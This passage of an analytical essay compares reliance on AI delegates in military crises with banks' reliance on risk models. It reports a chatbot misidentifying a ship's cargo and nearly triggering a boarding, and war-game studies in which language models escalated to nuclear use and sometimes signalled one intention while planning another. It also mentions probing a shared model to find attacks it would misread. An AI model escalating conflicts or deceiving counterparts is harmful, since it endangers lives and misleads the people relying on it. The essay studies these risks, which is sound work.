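Nobody has measured η for a confrontation between states, and it probably varies with the state's aim. A state that only wants to keep one strait open gains almost nothing from exposure beyond a certain point, so its η is high. η may be low for a state that wants to dominate its region, because it can always find a use for more exposure.

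Some of the risk may also be independent of the exposure the state chooses. *Modelling risk responses*, a post on a forum about reducing global risks, argues that a large part of the risk of nuclear war probably comes from accidental use, which needn't grow when states become bolder. To include this accidental risk in the model, let the chance of disaster be q(x + a), where a is fixed. The state still chooses x = B/(q′C), but with a correct estimate its expected loss is now B + qCa. The second term shrinks as the delegate improves, so the larger exposure cancels only part of the gain.

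Psychologists and economists call this kind of response to safety measures risk compensation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarizes one theory that people have a personal target level of risk and another that treats the response as ordinary economic behavior. Hedlund's 2000 review found risk compensation in some settings and not in others, depending on whether people could see the safety measure, thought it affected them, had a reason to change their behavior, and were free to do so. Most of this research concerns personal injury and health, but a leader who follows a delegate's record, believes in it, wants an advantage over a rival, and commands the armed forces would meet all four conditions.

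Security at nuclear plants is a closer case, though the evidence is thin. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards can make a plant less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) lists his three reasons in *How a System Backfires*: one error can disable all the guards, each guard may leave the work to the others, and the plant may overcompensate by taking more risks. A simulation supported two of the three. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn cites interviews with guards as some evidence that such effects occurred at American plants after 2001, but argues that extra guards could still bring a substantial net benefit. Similarly, a state that takes more risks because it trusts its AI delegate may lose only part of the safety the delegate provides.

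*AI Safety* (2024) makes a more pessimistic argument about AI in general, using the example of a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she falls from higher up and is hurt more badly than if she had slipped at four feet. The argument is valid if failure is certain and the safety measure only delays it. But some of a delegate's possible failures never happen, and people can correct others in time.

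### Adding a rival

In the small model, the state's opponent never reacts. Stafford and colleagues study a race in which two states react to each other, and each wants to be the first to use a new technology successfully. They use "AI weapons" as shorthand for any use of AI to gain power over other states, including advice on a rival's intentions.

Each state's knowledge of the technology is at one of three levels and has some chance of moving up in each period. At the top level, the technology is safe. Below that, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. With AI delegates, the powerful version might be one with authority to act, and the weaker one an adviser whose work people check. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but a higher risk of disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1,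 and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which lies between 0 and 1. Stafford and colleagues call e enmity because it measures how badly a state wants to stop the other from winning.

In the low-enmity example, e is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of disaster, both states always use it. If the chance is above about 20%, both wait, and they use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 25% to 15% therefore leads both states to stop waiting and always use the most powerful version.

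Solving the model with the same numbers for two states that are level at the middle stage gives the total chance that the race ends in disaster:

| Risk of each use of the most powerful version | Low enmity (e = 0.3) | High enmity (e = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% (both use the weaker version) | 26% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 8% | 8% | 8% |

With low enmity, the first improvement nearly doubles the danger, and the risk of each use has to fall to about 8% before the race is safer than at the start. With high enmity, both states were already using the most powerful version when each use carried a 25% risk, so every improvement reduces the danger. Safety research is therefore most likely to increase the danger between moderate rivals who have so far held back. Lower enmity never increases the danger in any of the paper's examples.

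The states in this model know the risks exactly, but overconfidence can add to the danger from competition. If two moderate rivals believed that the risk of each use was 15% when it was really 25%, both would use the powerful version, and the chance of disaster would be 26% instead of 9%.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a chance of winning, the laggard takes the risk of using that technology before it is safe. They compare the laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. A laggard that catches up can get the same performance more safely. A state with a second-rate AI delegate might therefore rely on its delegate more than a state with a good one would.

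These results are theoretical and come from a paper marked as preliminary. Where the model has several possible outcomes, the paper looks at the safest one, so the outcome between real rivals could be less safe. It also assumes that both states would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

Missile defense is an older example of protection that can increase danger. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, models a crisis in which two states keep raising the risk of nuclear war until one of them backs down. A state's resolve is the highest risk of a nuclear strike that it will accept in order to prevail. If winning is worth w, a strike costs d and backing down costs nothing, resolve is

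R = w / (w + (1 − e)d)

Here e is the effectiveness of the missile defense, from 0 to 1, not enmity. A state that accepts a 10% risk without a defense will accept 18% if its defense stops half of the missiles, and 53% if it stops nine in ten.

Suppose the United States faces a smaller nuclear state that cares much more about the dispute. With no defense, the United States gives way early and the risk stays low. A fairly good defense makes it willing to push harder, so neither side can be sure which will back down first. In Powell's calculations, as the defense improves, the chance that a nuclear weapon hits the United States keeps rising until the defense is very effective. The chance that the other state launches one falls below its original level only when the defense is almost perfect. This can happen without overconfidence. The United States is better off on average by its own reckoning,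 because it wins more disputes, but it is more likely to suffer a nuclear strike.

A delegate could raise or lower the risk in such a crisis. A state might push harder if its delegate made accidental war seem less likely. In a later model by Powell, a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side, so a delegate that described the defender as irresolute could lead the challenger to use more. But in the 2003 model, a crisis happens only when it is unclear which state is more resolute. If delegates helped both governments judge this correctly, the less resolute state would back down at the start and there would be no crisis. Some scholars also doubt that governments deliberately create a risk of accidental war, since leaders have usually tried hard to keep control of events.

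### Testing the analogy

Banks could pass part of their losses on to lenders, while nobody could compensate a leader for a nuclear war. This difference weakens any lesson from finance that depends on bonuses or limited liability. But in the small model, the state bears the whole of C and still accepts more exposure when it thinks failure is less likely. Stafford and colleagues distinguish risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an action seems less likely to cause harm, from moral hazard, in which somebody else bears the harm. The analogy requires only risk compensation. Moral hazard may add to it in smaller conflicts, where soldiers and foreign civilians suffer most of the losses and where, according to an article published by CSIS, an American research institute, leaders don't take everyone's losses into account.

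Fear of ruin might keep exposure low however good the delegate seemed, but that depends on what the leader limits. Refusing to base aircraft within 100 kilometers of a rival limits exposure itself, so a better delegate makes the state safer. If the leader instead refuses to accept more than a 1% chance of disaster, the limit applies to an estimate, and exposure can grow as the estimated failure rate falls. In the small model, this rule allows an exposure of 1 when the estimated rate is 1%, and an exposure of 10 when it is 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.5%, a leader with an exposure of 10 is running a 5% risk. Value-at-risk limits have this weakness, and a stricter limit doesn't remove it. With the same error in the estimate, a leader who would accept only a 0.1% chance of disaster would be running five times that risk.

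Fear of nuclear war also restrains smaller conflicts less than large ones. The CSIS article describes the stability–instability paradox, in which nuclear deterrence makes war between nuclear states less likely but gives them more confidence to fight at lower levels, as India and Pakistan have done in skirmishes. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, a formal model of accidental nuclear escalation, predicts that the nuclear era will be more peaceful but that the conflicts that do occur may be more aggressive. Trust in AI delegates is therefore more likely to lead states to accept more risk in blockades, cyberattacks and border clashes, which can still escalate, than in decisions to start a nuclear war.

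A bigger problem for the analogy is that state rivalry has no daily prices or margin calls. Because a state faces no forced sales, it can survive a temporary setback that could ruin a hedge fund.

But a bank can also learn from prices that something is wrong, while a state gets few such warnings. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* compares leaders with weather forecasters, who predict rain well because they make many forecasts and soon learn whether they were right. Nuclear crises provide very few data points. Near misses are the closest equivalent to a bank's warnings, but they are ambiguous. A Hudson Institute study of launch decisions discusses what Sagan calls "the catch 22 of close calls": a false alarm that didn't lead to a launch may show that the safeguards work, or that they nearly failed.

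States may also react to a shock in the opposite way from banks. A bank in trouble has to shrink, but a state that has made public commitments often adds forces when a rival challenges it, because retreating would break those commitments. If both sides do this, exposure grows during the crisis, when the delegates' assessments are least reliable. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* compares the danger with the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to each other and American share prices fell by about 9% within minutes. No authority can halt two armies at once the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone.

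An AI delegate, unlike a formula, can warn its user. The Gaussian copula returned a price whether or not the loans resembled anything in its data, while a delegate could point out that it had never seen this type of missile and advise waiting. If a delegate that fails 0.5% of the time warned of four out of five failures, and the state always acted on the warnings, the effective failure rate would be 0.1%, and the estimate behind the tenfold exposure in the example would be correct.

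However, the warnings would have to work in a crisis, and the state would need enough time to use them. Arland's commander had about four minutes. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming program at the Hoover Institution, doubts that current systems are candid enough. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, she argues that many AI agents are designed to inspire confidence and that they understate how uncertain their recommendations are. She also expects authoritarian leaders who distrust their officers to prefer loyal AI agents that support what the leader already wants. Such a leader would probably get few unwelcome warnings.

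Human advisers fail in crises too. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, later said that the world "came within a hair breadth of nuclear war" (quoted in Toton). Leaders are often overconfident, and those who value loyalty over competence tend to have advisers who don't contradict them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that advanced AI might reduce the misperceptions that lead to war, but warn that leaders could rely on it too much and have less time to decide. A state that refused a delegate because it was imperfect could be left with a worse human adviser. At the same exposure, an adviser who fails 1% of the time would be twice as dangerous as a delegate that fails 0.5% of the time.

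This is a good reason to use delegates, but it doesn't justify accepting larger stakes. Governments know that their human advisers make mistakes, which is one reason they keep reserves and avoid depending on a single person's judgement. Human advisers in different capitals also make different mistakes. If two rivals bought delegates from the same company, or from companies that trained them on similar data, both delegates could misread the same event in the same way, just as banks using similar risk models did.

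## What military use and simulated crises show so far

The United States has been at war with Iran since February 28, 2026, and AI systems have helped its commanders choose what to strike. The war and several recent experiments provide evidence on three questions: whether people rely on AI more than its accuracy justifies, whether AI escalates, and whether relying on AI leads a leader to accept larger stakes. The financial cases are a precedent only for the third. The questions need separate answers because a leader can trust a bad system while keeping the stakes small, and an aggressive system can do harm even if its record led nobody to raise the stakes.

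### AI in the war with Iran

The main system is the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it collected and combined information on enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources. Anthropic's chatbot Claude is one part of this larger system, according to Defense One (2026), though some early reports gave the impression that Claude was running the targeting.

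The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarizes newspaper reports on what Maven produced. According to the *Washington Post*, Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The *Guardian* reports that Maven also recommends weapons, taking into account stockpiles and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

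American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Experts cited by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ put the first day at roughly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold increase.

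The saving in staff may be larger than the gain in speed. Before the war, an American army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). But people who prepare targets by hand can also notice mistakes, so a smaller staff may be less able to catch them. At a purely illustrative error rate of 1%, 13,000 strikes would include 130 mistakes.

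In late February, an American missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed 175 people, by Defense One's figure. The evidence so far suggests that AI, which critics suspected, was not the cause. The two main failures investigators found were that people missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that the military's systems did not exchange information, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blame people. They say the military would have chosen the Revolutionary Guard complex in Minab in advance, from intelligence and satellite images, whereas its AI is mostly designed to identify unknown or moving targets. The pace of the campaign may still have made people more likely to miss the note.

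It is harder to say whether trust in these systems made the government bolder. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the administration put an "unprecedented level of faith" in them. Former officials told him the systems largely did what they were programmed to do. Yet nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz.

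Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses the systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems don't measure whether more strikes lead to victory, and he thinks leaders have confused carrying out more strikes with winning. Value-at-risk (VaR) similarly made it easy to confuse how often large losses occur with how large they can be.

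This is one expert's reading of a war that was still going on, and nobody knows what the government would have done without Maven. It might have attacked anyway, with fewer strikes a day. Maven also made each strike easier to plan, which gives even a commander who distrusts the system a reason to order more strikes.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

A near-confrontation in the spring of 2026 shows in more detail how an AI error can reach people who don't know AI was involved. CNN broke the story on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). During the war, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

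Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.

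Four anonymous sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake, and called the operation off.

The analyst relied too much on the chatbot. The officers who prepared to board the ship made a different mistake. They trusted an intelligence report in the usual format, as the teams that rated CDOs had trusted the ratings of the mortgage bonds, and they seem to have learned only at the end that AI had helped produce the report. Training officers to be skeptical of chatbots would not have helped unless they had also known from the report that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

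The check that worked was a second review of the evidence by people who could still stop the operation. It came very late, but intercepting a ship is slow enough that there was still time for it. The commander in the invented crisis had about four minutes, which was too little time for such a review.

CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source said that the report "almost started a war", but a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic protest. Human analysts also make serious mistakes, as American intelligence did about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

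The case is also a poor match for leverage. The military accepted a much larger exposure because of an AI system's output, not because the system had a good record.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Experiments can measure automation bias, the tendency to accept wrong advice from AI. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. To match the cadets, the comparison group included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

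Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and had to decide from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

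In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to check the answer themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

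So wrong advice misled the cadets about half as often. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training probably helped, but acknowledge that the study cannot prove this. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice images right. The public got 52%, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment includes practice scores, but five images are a rough measure of skill. Chatbots also became common in the three years between the surveys, which could matter too.

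Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrust algorithms much more often than they over-rely on them. The figure is probably misleading. They count advice as followed only if participants changed their answer to match it, so participants who already agreed with correct advice seem to count as having rejected it. The AI was right in about half of the trials, so rejecting correct advice in 45% of all trials would mean rejecting it roughly nine times in ten. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust.

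Rejecting good advice can still be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under extreme stress.

A less prominent result is closer to the financial cases. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in real life it usually would be. But in this experiment, the advisers described as extensively tested were wrong just as often as the others, so the cadets were trusting a reputation, as LTCM's lenders had.

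Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A delegate's good record may therefore make its users less likely to catch its rare mistakes.

The study can't show how officers would behave in a war, because participants lost nothing by being wrong and the cadets were students, not commanders. It also doesn't cover mistakes people make because an AI system failed to warn them. Kahn and colleagues add that an army could instruct soldiers, through its procedures, to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants, in which case even well-trained individuals would follow bad advice.

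### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied whether AI itself escalates by having language models play the leaders of countries. The best-known early experiment, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest because its models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, are out of date. Five models each played eight countries over 14 simulated days, and all five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases nuclear.

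In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of that experiment to see whether an ordinary user could make a model more cautious. They chose Mistral 7B, a small model, because it had little safety training and would be hard to restrain. Each day, each country chose from 27 actions, which scored from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

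The two kinds of change tested were lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, and adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added a summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
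| Asked the model to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked the model to think about how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted greatly reduced escalation, while telling it what researchers know about escalation had very little effect. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

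The results don't support a conclusion that strong, because each version had only ten games. The original version produced about six nuclear actions and the de-escalation version produced none, but ten games without a nuclear action are compatible with a chance of nuclear use as high as 26% per game. Every version still escalated over the 14 days. The score also doesn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a country that always gave in would score very well. The experiment does show that a model's aggressiveness can depend heavily on a few words of instruction. A government may therefore be able to get a cautious adviser with little effort, and could probably get an aggressive one the same way.

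Kenneth Payne of King's College London used far more capable models in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and sometimes signaled one intention while planning another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing badly, though some reduced the level of violence.

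Better reasoning evidently did not make these models peaceful. But a model that plays a leader in a war game may be acting the part, and might not give a real government the same advice. The simulated crises used by Payne and by Elbaum and Panter also differ too much for the results to show whether newer models are more aggressive than older ones, or whether a short instruction would have made Payne's models less aggressive.

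In both experiments, the models acted as the leaders. No human had to decide how far to trust them, so the results cannot show whether trust leads people to accept larger stakes.

### How to test whether reliance raises the stakes

As of December 2026, part of the comparison with finance already holds. The United States relies on AI for military decisions on a large scale, and at least one serious error came close to causing an armed operation. None of these studies measured whether a good record leads people to accept more exposure. The closest evidence is the cadets' response to the "extensively tested" label, but they could only accept or reject advice, not increase their exposure because they trusted it.

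An experiment on this question would have to let participants choose the stakes themselves. Each participant could lead a country through a series of simulated crises with the help of an adviser. Before each crisis, the participant would decide how large a force to send to the border, what to promise allies, whether local commanders may fire without asking, and how long analysts have to check the adviser's assessments. These choices would make up the participant's exposure.

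The researchers would then vary four things independently:

- the record that participants see, such as 20 or 200 assessments without a failure
- the adviser's true failure rate
- whether participants think the adviser is an AI system or a human
- whether they can choose their exposure or have to keep it fixed

The experiment would mainly measure how much exposure participants choose before they know how the crisis ends. Disasters would be too rare to be a good measure, because an adviser that fails 0.5% of the time would fail only about twice in 400 crises. Multiplying exposure by the true failure rate gives the expected loss without waiting for failures. If participants who see 200 successes accept more than ten times the exposure of those who see 20, they are taking more risk than the longer record can justify. Comparing the AI adviser with the human one would show whether people respond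 to AI in particular or to any adviser with a good record.

A further variation could test whether participants take on exposure because they believe the adviser's assessments or because those assessments give them permission. The researchers would tell some participants about the adviser's weaknesses, and tell some that their government accepts its assessments as sufficient justification. If exposure fell after the warning, that would suggest belief plays a role. If it rose after official acceptance, even among participants who had read the warning, that would suggest permission does too.

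Participants in a game risk very little, however, so a government's own records would also help. If military commands adopt an AI system at different times, much as German banks moved their loans to the new capital rules in stages, researchers with access to their records could check whether deployments, alert levels and delegated authority rose after each adoption. They would have to consider that commands facing a crisis might adopt the system first.

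### The same models on both sides

Crowding could also arise between rival states, and some already show signs of sharing suppliers. Claude is used in Maven, and CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports Anthropic's disclosure that an Iran-linked adversary used Claude to try to target American naval forces.

The US military is also coming to rely on fewer systems. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that officials told CNN different parts of the government still use different AI tools with different safety standards. But a former senior official said the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". If so, two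 tools with different names may make the same mistakes, much as LTCM's trades in different markets turned out to be the same bet.

Suppose a clash starts only if both sides misread the same incident, and each side's delegate misreads 1% of incidents. If the errors are independent, both misread one incident in 10,000. If both governments use the same model and it always makes the same mistakes for each, both misread one incident in 100, a hundred times as many.

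Real errors would probably overlap less than this because the two governments would give the model different data and instructions. Elbaum and Panter describe a study by Jensen and colleagues in which models acted most aggressively when playing the United States or Britain, so the same model may assess an incident differently depending on which government uses it. Researchers could measure the overlap by giving two copies of one model the same ambiguous incidents from opposite sides, counting how often both get an incident wrong, and then repeating the test with two different models.

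Sharing a model could also reduce the danger. Before moving its warships, a government could use its own copy to predict how the rival's delegate would interpret the move, and choose a route that would not look like an attack. But it could also use that copy to find an attack that the delegate would mistake for an exercise.

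## Limits that do not depend on the model

A government that relies on an AI delegate can try to make it more accurate, or it can limit how much damage a mistake would do. Bank regulators did some of both after 2008. They kept the risk models but made them more cautious, and they added other limits as a backstop, only some of which hold when the model is wrong.

### A cap on total assets

The leverage ratio sets a minimum amount of capital per dollar of assets, however safe the assets seem. It is calculated as capital divided by assets, so a 4% minimum limits leverage to 25 to 1. The Basel Committee added it to the international standards after the crisis, although Canada and the United States had used versions since the early 1980s.

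The bank in the earlier example has $1 billion of equity and keeps just enough equity to cover its value-at-risk (VaR). The table shows the same bank with a 4% leverage ratio added to its VaR rule.

| Unit VaR | Assets allowed by the VaR rule | Assets allowed with the leverage ratio too |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| 2.5% | $40 billion | $25 billion |
| 8% | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion |

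When unit VaR falls to 2.5%, the leverage ratio stops the bank from borrowing another $15 billion. A 4% fall in assets then uses up the bank's equity, but without the ratio it would also leave lenders $600 million short. If unit VaR later jumps to 8%, the bank has to sell $12.5 billion of assets instead of $27.5 billion.

The cap itself can also force sales. If the bank loses 1% of its $25 billion in assets, its equity falls to $750 million, which supports only $18.75 billion in assets at a 4% ratio. It then has to sell $6 billion, even if its VaR model shows no change in risk. A bank that had stayed well below the cap would not have to sell.

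A leverage ratio also makes understating risk less profitable. Suppose the bank's true unit VaR is 8% but it reports 2.5%. Under the VaR rule alone, the false figure lets it hold an extra $27.5 billion of assets. Adding the leverage ratio cuts the extra to $12.5 billion. *Are Bank Capital Ratios Pro-Cyclical?* (Brei and Gambacorta, 2015) describes a model in which Blum (2008) makes this argument for using both limits, since regulators can't fully check a bank's own risk estimates.

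### Evidence on the leverage ratio

Brei and Gambacorta also tested when such a limit would tighten. They used the 1995 to 2012 accounts of 105 international banks from 14 rich countries to compare the leverage ratio with the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, in which assets judged safer count for less. In normal times, the leverage ratio was the tighter constraint in booms and the looser one in recessions. Both ratios worked less well during the crisis.

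So a leverage ratio would have restrained banks at about the right time. The study can't show how much it would have reduced their losses, because many of these banks weren't subject to one then. The United States had one, and it didn't prevent Citigroup's enormous losses on CDOs. But that ratio counted only assets on a bank's balance sheet and didn't apply to investment banks such as Lehman Brothers.

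The main objection to a flat cap is that it encourages banks to hold riskier assets. Suppose that, after funding costs, government bonds earn 0.2% a year and business loans earn 1%. The bonds have a unit VaR of 0.5% and the loans 4%. Under the VaR rule, $1 billion of equity supports $200 billion of bonds, which earn $400 million, or $25 billion of loans, which earn $250 million. With a 4% leverage ratio, the bank can hold only $25 billion of either. The bonds then earn $50 million and the loans still earn $250 million, so the bank has a reason to switch to loans.

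The VaR rule therefore pushes a bank towards whatever the model rates as safe, while the flat cap pushes it towards whatever pays most. Theoretical work since the 1980s has predicted the flat cap's effect when capital costs more than debt, but not its size. Using both limits reduces both problems but doesn't eliminate them.

American regulators gave this objection as a reason for loosening the rule in November 2025. OCC (2025), a notice from one regulator, says that the leverage ratio should be a backstop and should not discourage the largest banks from low-risk, low-return business. These banking groups had needed a 2% buffer on top of the standard 3%. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies approve revised supplementary leverage ratio standards for largest banks* (2025), the buffer is now half of a surcharge based on the group's importance to the financial system. For a group with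 a 2% surcharge, the total falls from 5% to 4%, and $1 billion of capital supports $25 billion of assets instead of $20 billion. The change took effect on April 1, 2026.

Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) reproduces regulators' estimates that, across the largest banks, the leverage ratio now requires 77% as much capital as the risk-based rules, down from 99%. Measured risk can therefore fall by about 23% before the leverage ratio becomes the tighter limit for the group as a whole, up from about 1%.

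The regulators had government bonds in mind. These rarely default, but their prices fall when interest rates rise, and UBS's losses began with assets that almost everyone thought were safe.

### Making the model look further into the tail

Expected shortfall is the average loss beyond the VaR threshold, which at 99% confidence means the average over the worst 1% of outcomes. The position described earlier, which loses $100 million with a probability of 0.5%, has a 99% VaR of zero. Half of its worst 1% of outcomes are the $100 million loss and the other half are roughly zero, so its expected shortfall is about $50 million. For ten such positions that all fail together, it is $500 million. With expected shortfall, a desk can no longer keep a large loss out of its risk measure by keeping the probability of that loss below 1%.

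The Basel standard uses expected shortfall at 97.5% confidence. For normally distributed returns this is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 2.33 for a 99% VaR, so the two measures differ substantially only when extreme losses are larger than the normal distribution predicts. A model still has to estimate those losses. A year of trading has only about six days beyond the 97.5% threshold, and in a calm year the losses on those days are smaller than the losses in a crisis.

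Stressed calibration uses data from a past crisis so that limits don't loosen in calm years. The share-index desk described earlier could hold $430 million or $715 million, depending on recent volatility. If the bank must use a crisis volatility of 3%, the desk can hold only $143 million in either case. This protects well against a repeat of the chosen crisis. It would have done much less for mortgage securities in 2006, because the available data contained no national fall in house prices.

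In March 2026, American regulators proposed replacing VaR in their rules for trading risk with a measure based on expected shortfall, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). Banks would need approval to use their own models, and Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that the models would be judged separately for each trading desk. Desks where the models were not good enough would use a standard formula.

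### Output floors

An output floor limits how much capital a bank can save by using its own model. Under the Basel standard, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. Banks can still use their own models, but they gain less from low estimates like those of the German banks discussed earlier.

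The American proposal is stricter than this for loans and looser for trading. It would abolish internal models for credit risk, so they would not need a floor. It would keep internal models for trading risk, and Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* notes that it rejects the Basel floor there. Banks' own estimates of trading risk would therefore have no floor in the market where VaR began.

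The rules for loans to companies also bring back banks' own judgment. Debevoise says a loan would get a risk weight of 65% if the bank's own rating system classed the borrower as investment grade. The 2023 version allowed this only for certain companies with publicly traded securities. If the usual weight is 100%, a favorable internal rating would cut the required capital by 35%. The bank would have to validate its rating system every year and compare its ratings with outside information, but it would still have the same incentive as the German banks.

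### Stress tests

A stress test estimates what a bank would lose in a particular disaster, regardless of how likely that disaster is. This would have helped with Lehman's 2005 forecast, which was wrong mainly about probabilities. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 test, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to Regulatory Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Normally, a bank that loses more capital in the test has to hold a larger buffer.

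The 2026 stress test results did not change banks' capital buffers, because the Federal Reserve froze the buffers until 2027 while it revised its models. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that the frozen buffers were out of date. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell less in the test than in any year since a reform in 2020. This could mean that the banks were stronger or that the test was easier. Barr had earlier described the proposed scenario as mild compared with previous ones.

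On September 30, the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to average each bank's stress test results over two years and to ask for public comments on its scenarios and models every year (Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The aim is to make the requirements more transparent and less volatile. A bank can't plan sensibly if its requirement jumps each year for reasons it can't see.

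But banks can search a published model for mistakes. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicts that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. If many banks do this, they will crowd into the same assets. They may also neglect their own models, which would create what Barr calls a "model monoculture". Barr estimates that the proposed changes to the models for credit, trading and operational losses would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in recent tests. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset much of this increase, but Barr doubts that the offset will last.

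These are a dissenter's predictions. They do have a precedent in the way banks used the rating agencies' software before 2008.

### Checking the models

American regulators have also told banks since 2011 to have their models validated by people who can criticize them independently. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 guidance in April, states that such critics need expertise, independence and enough standing to get something changed. The modellers who disliked the Gaussian copula had the expertise but usually lacked the standing.

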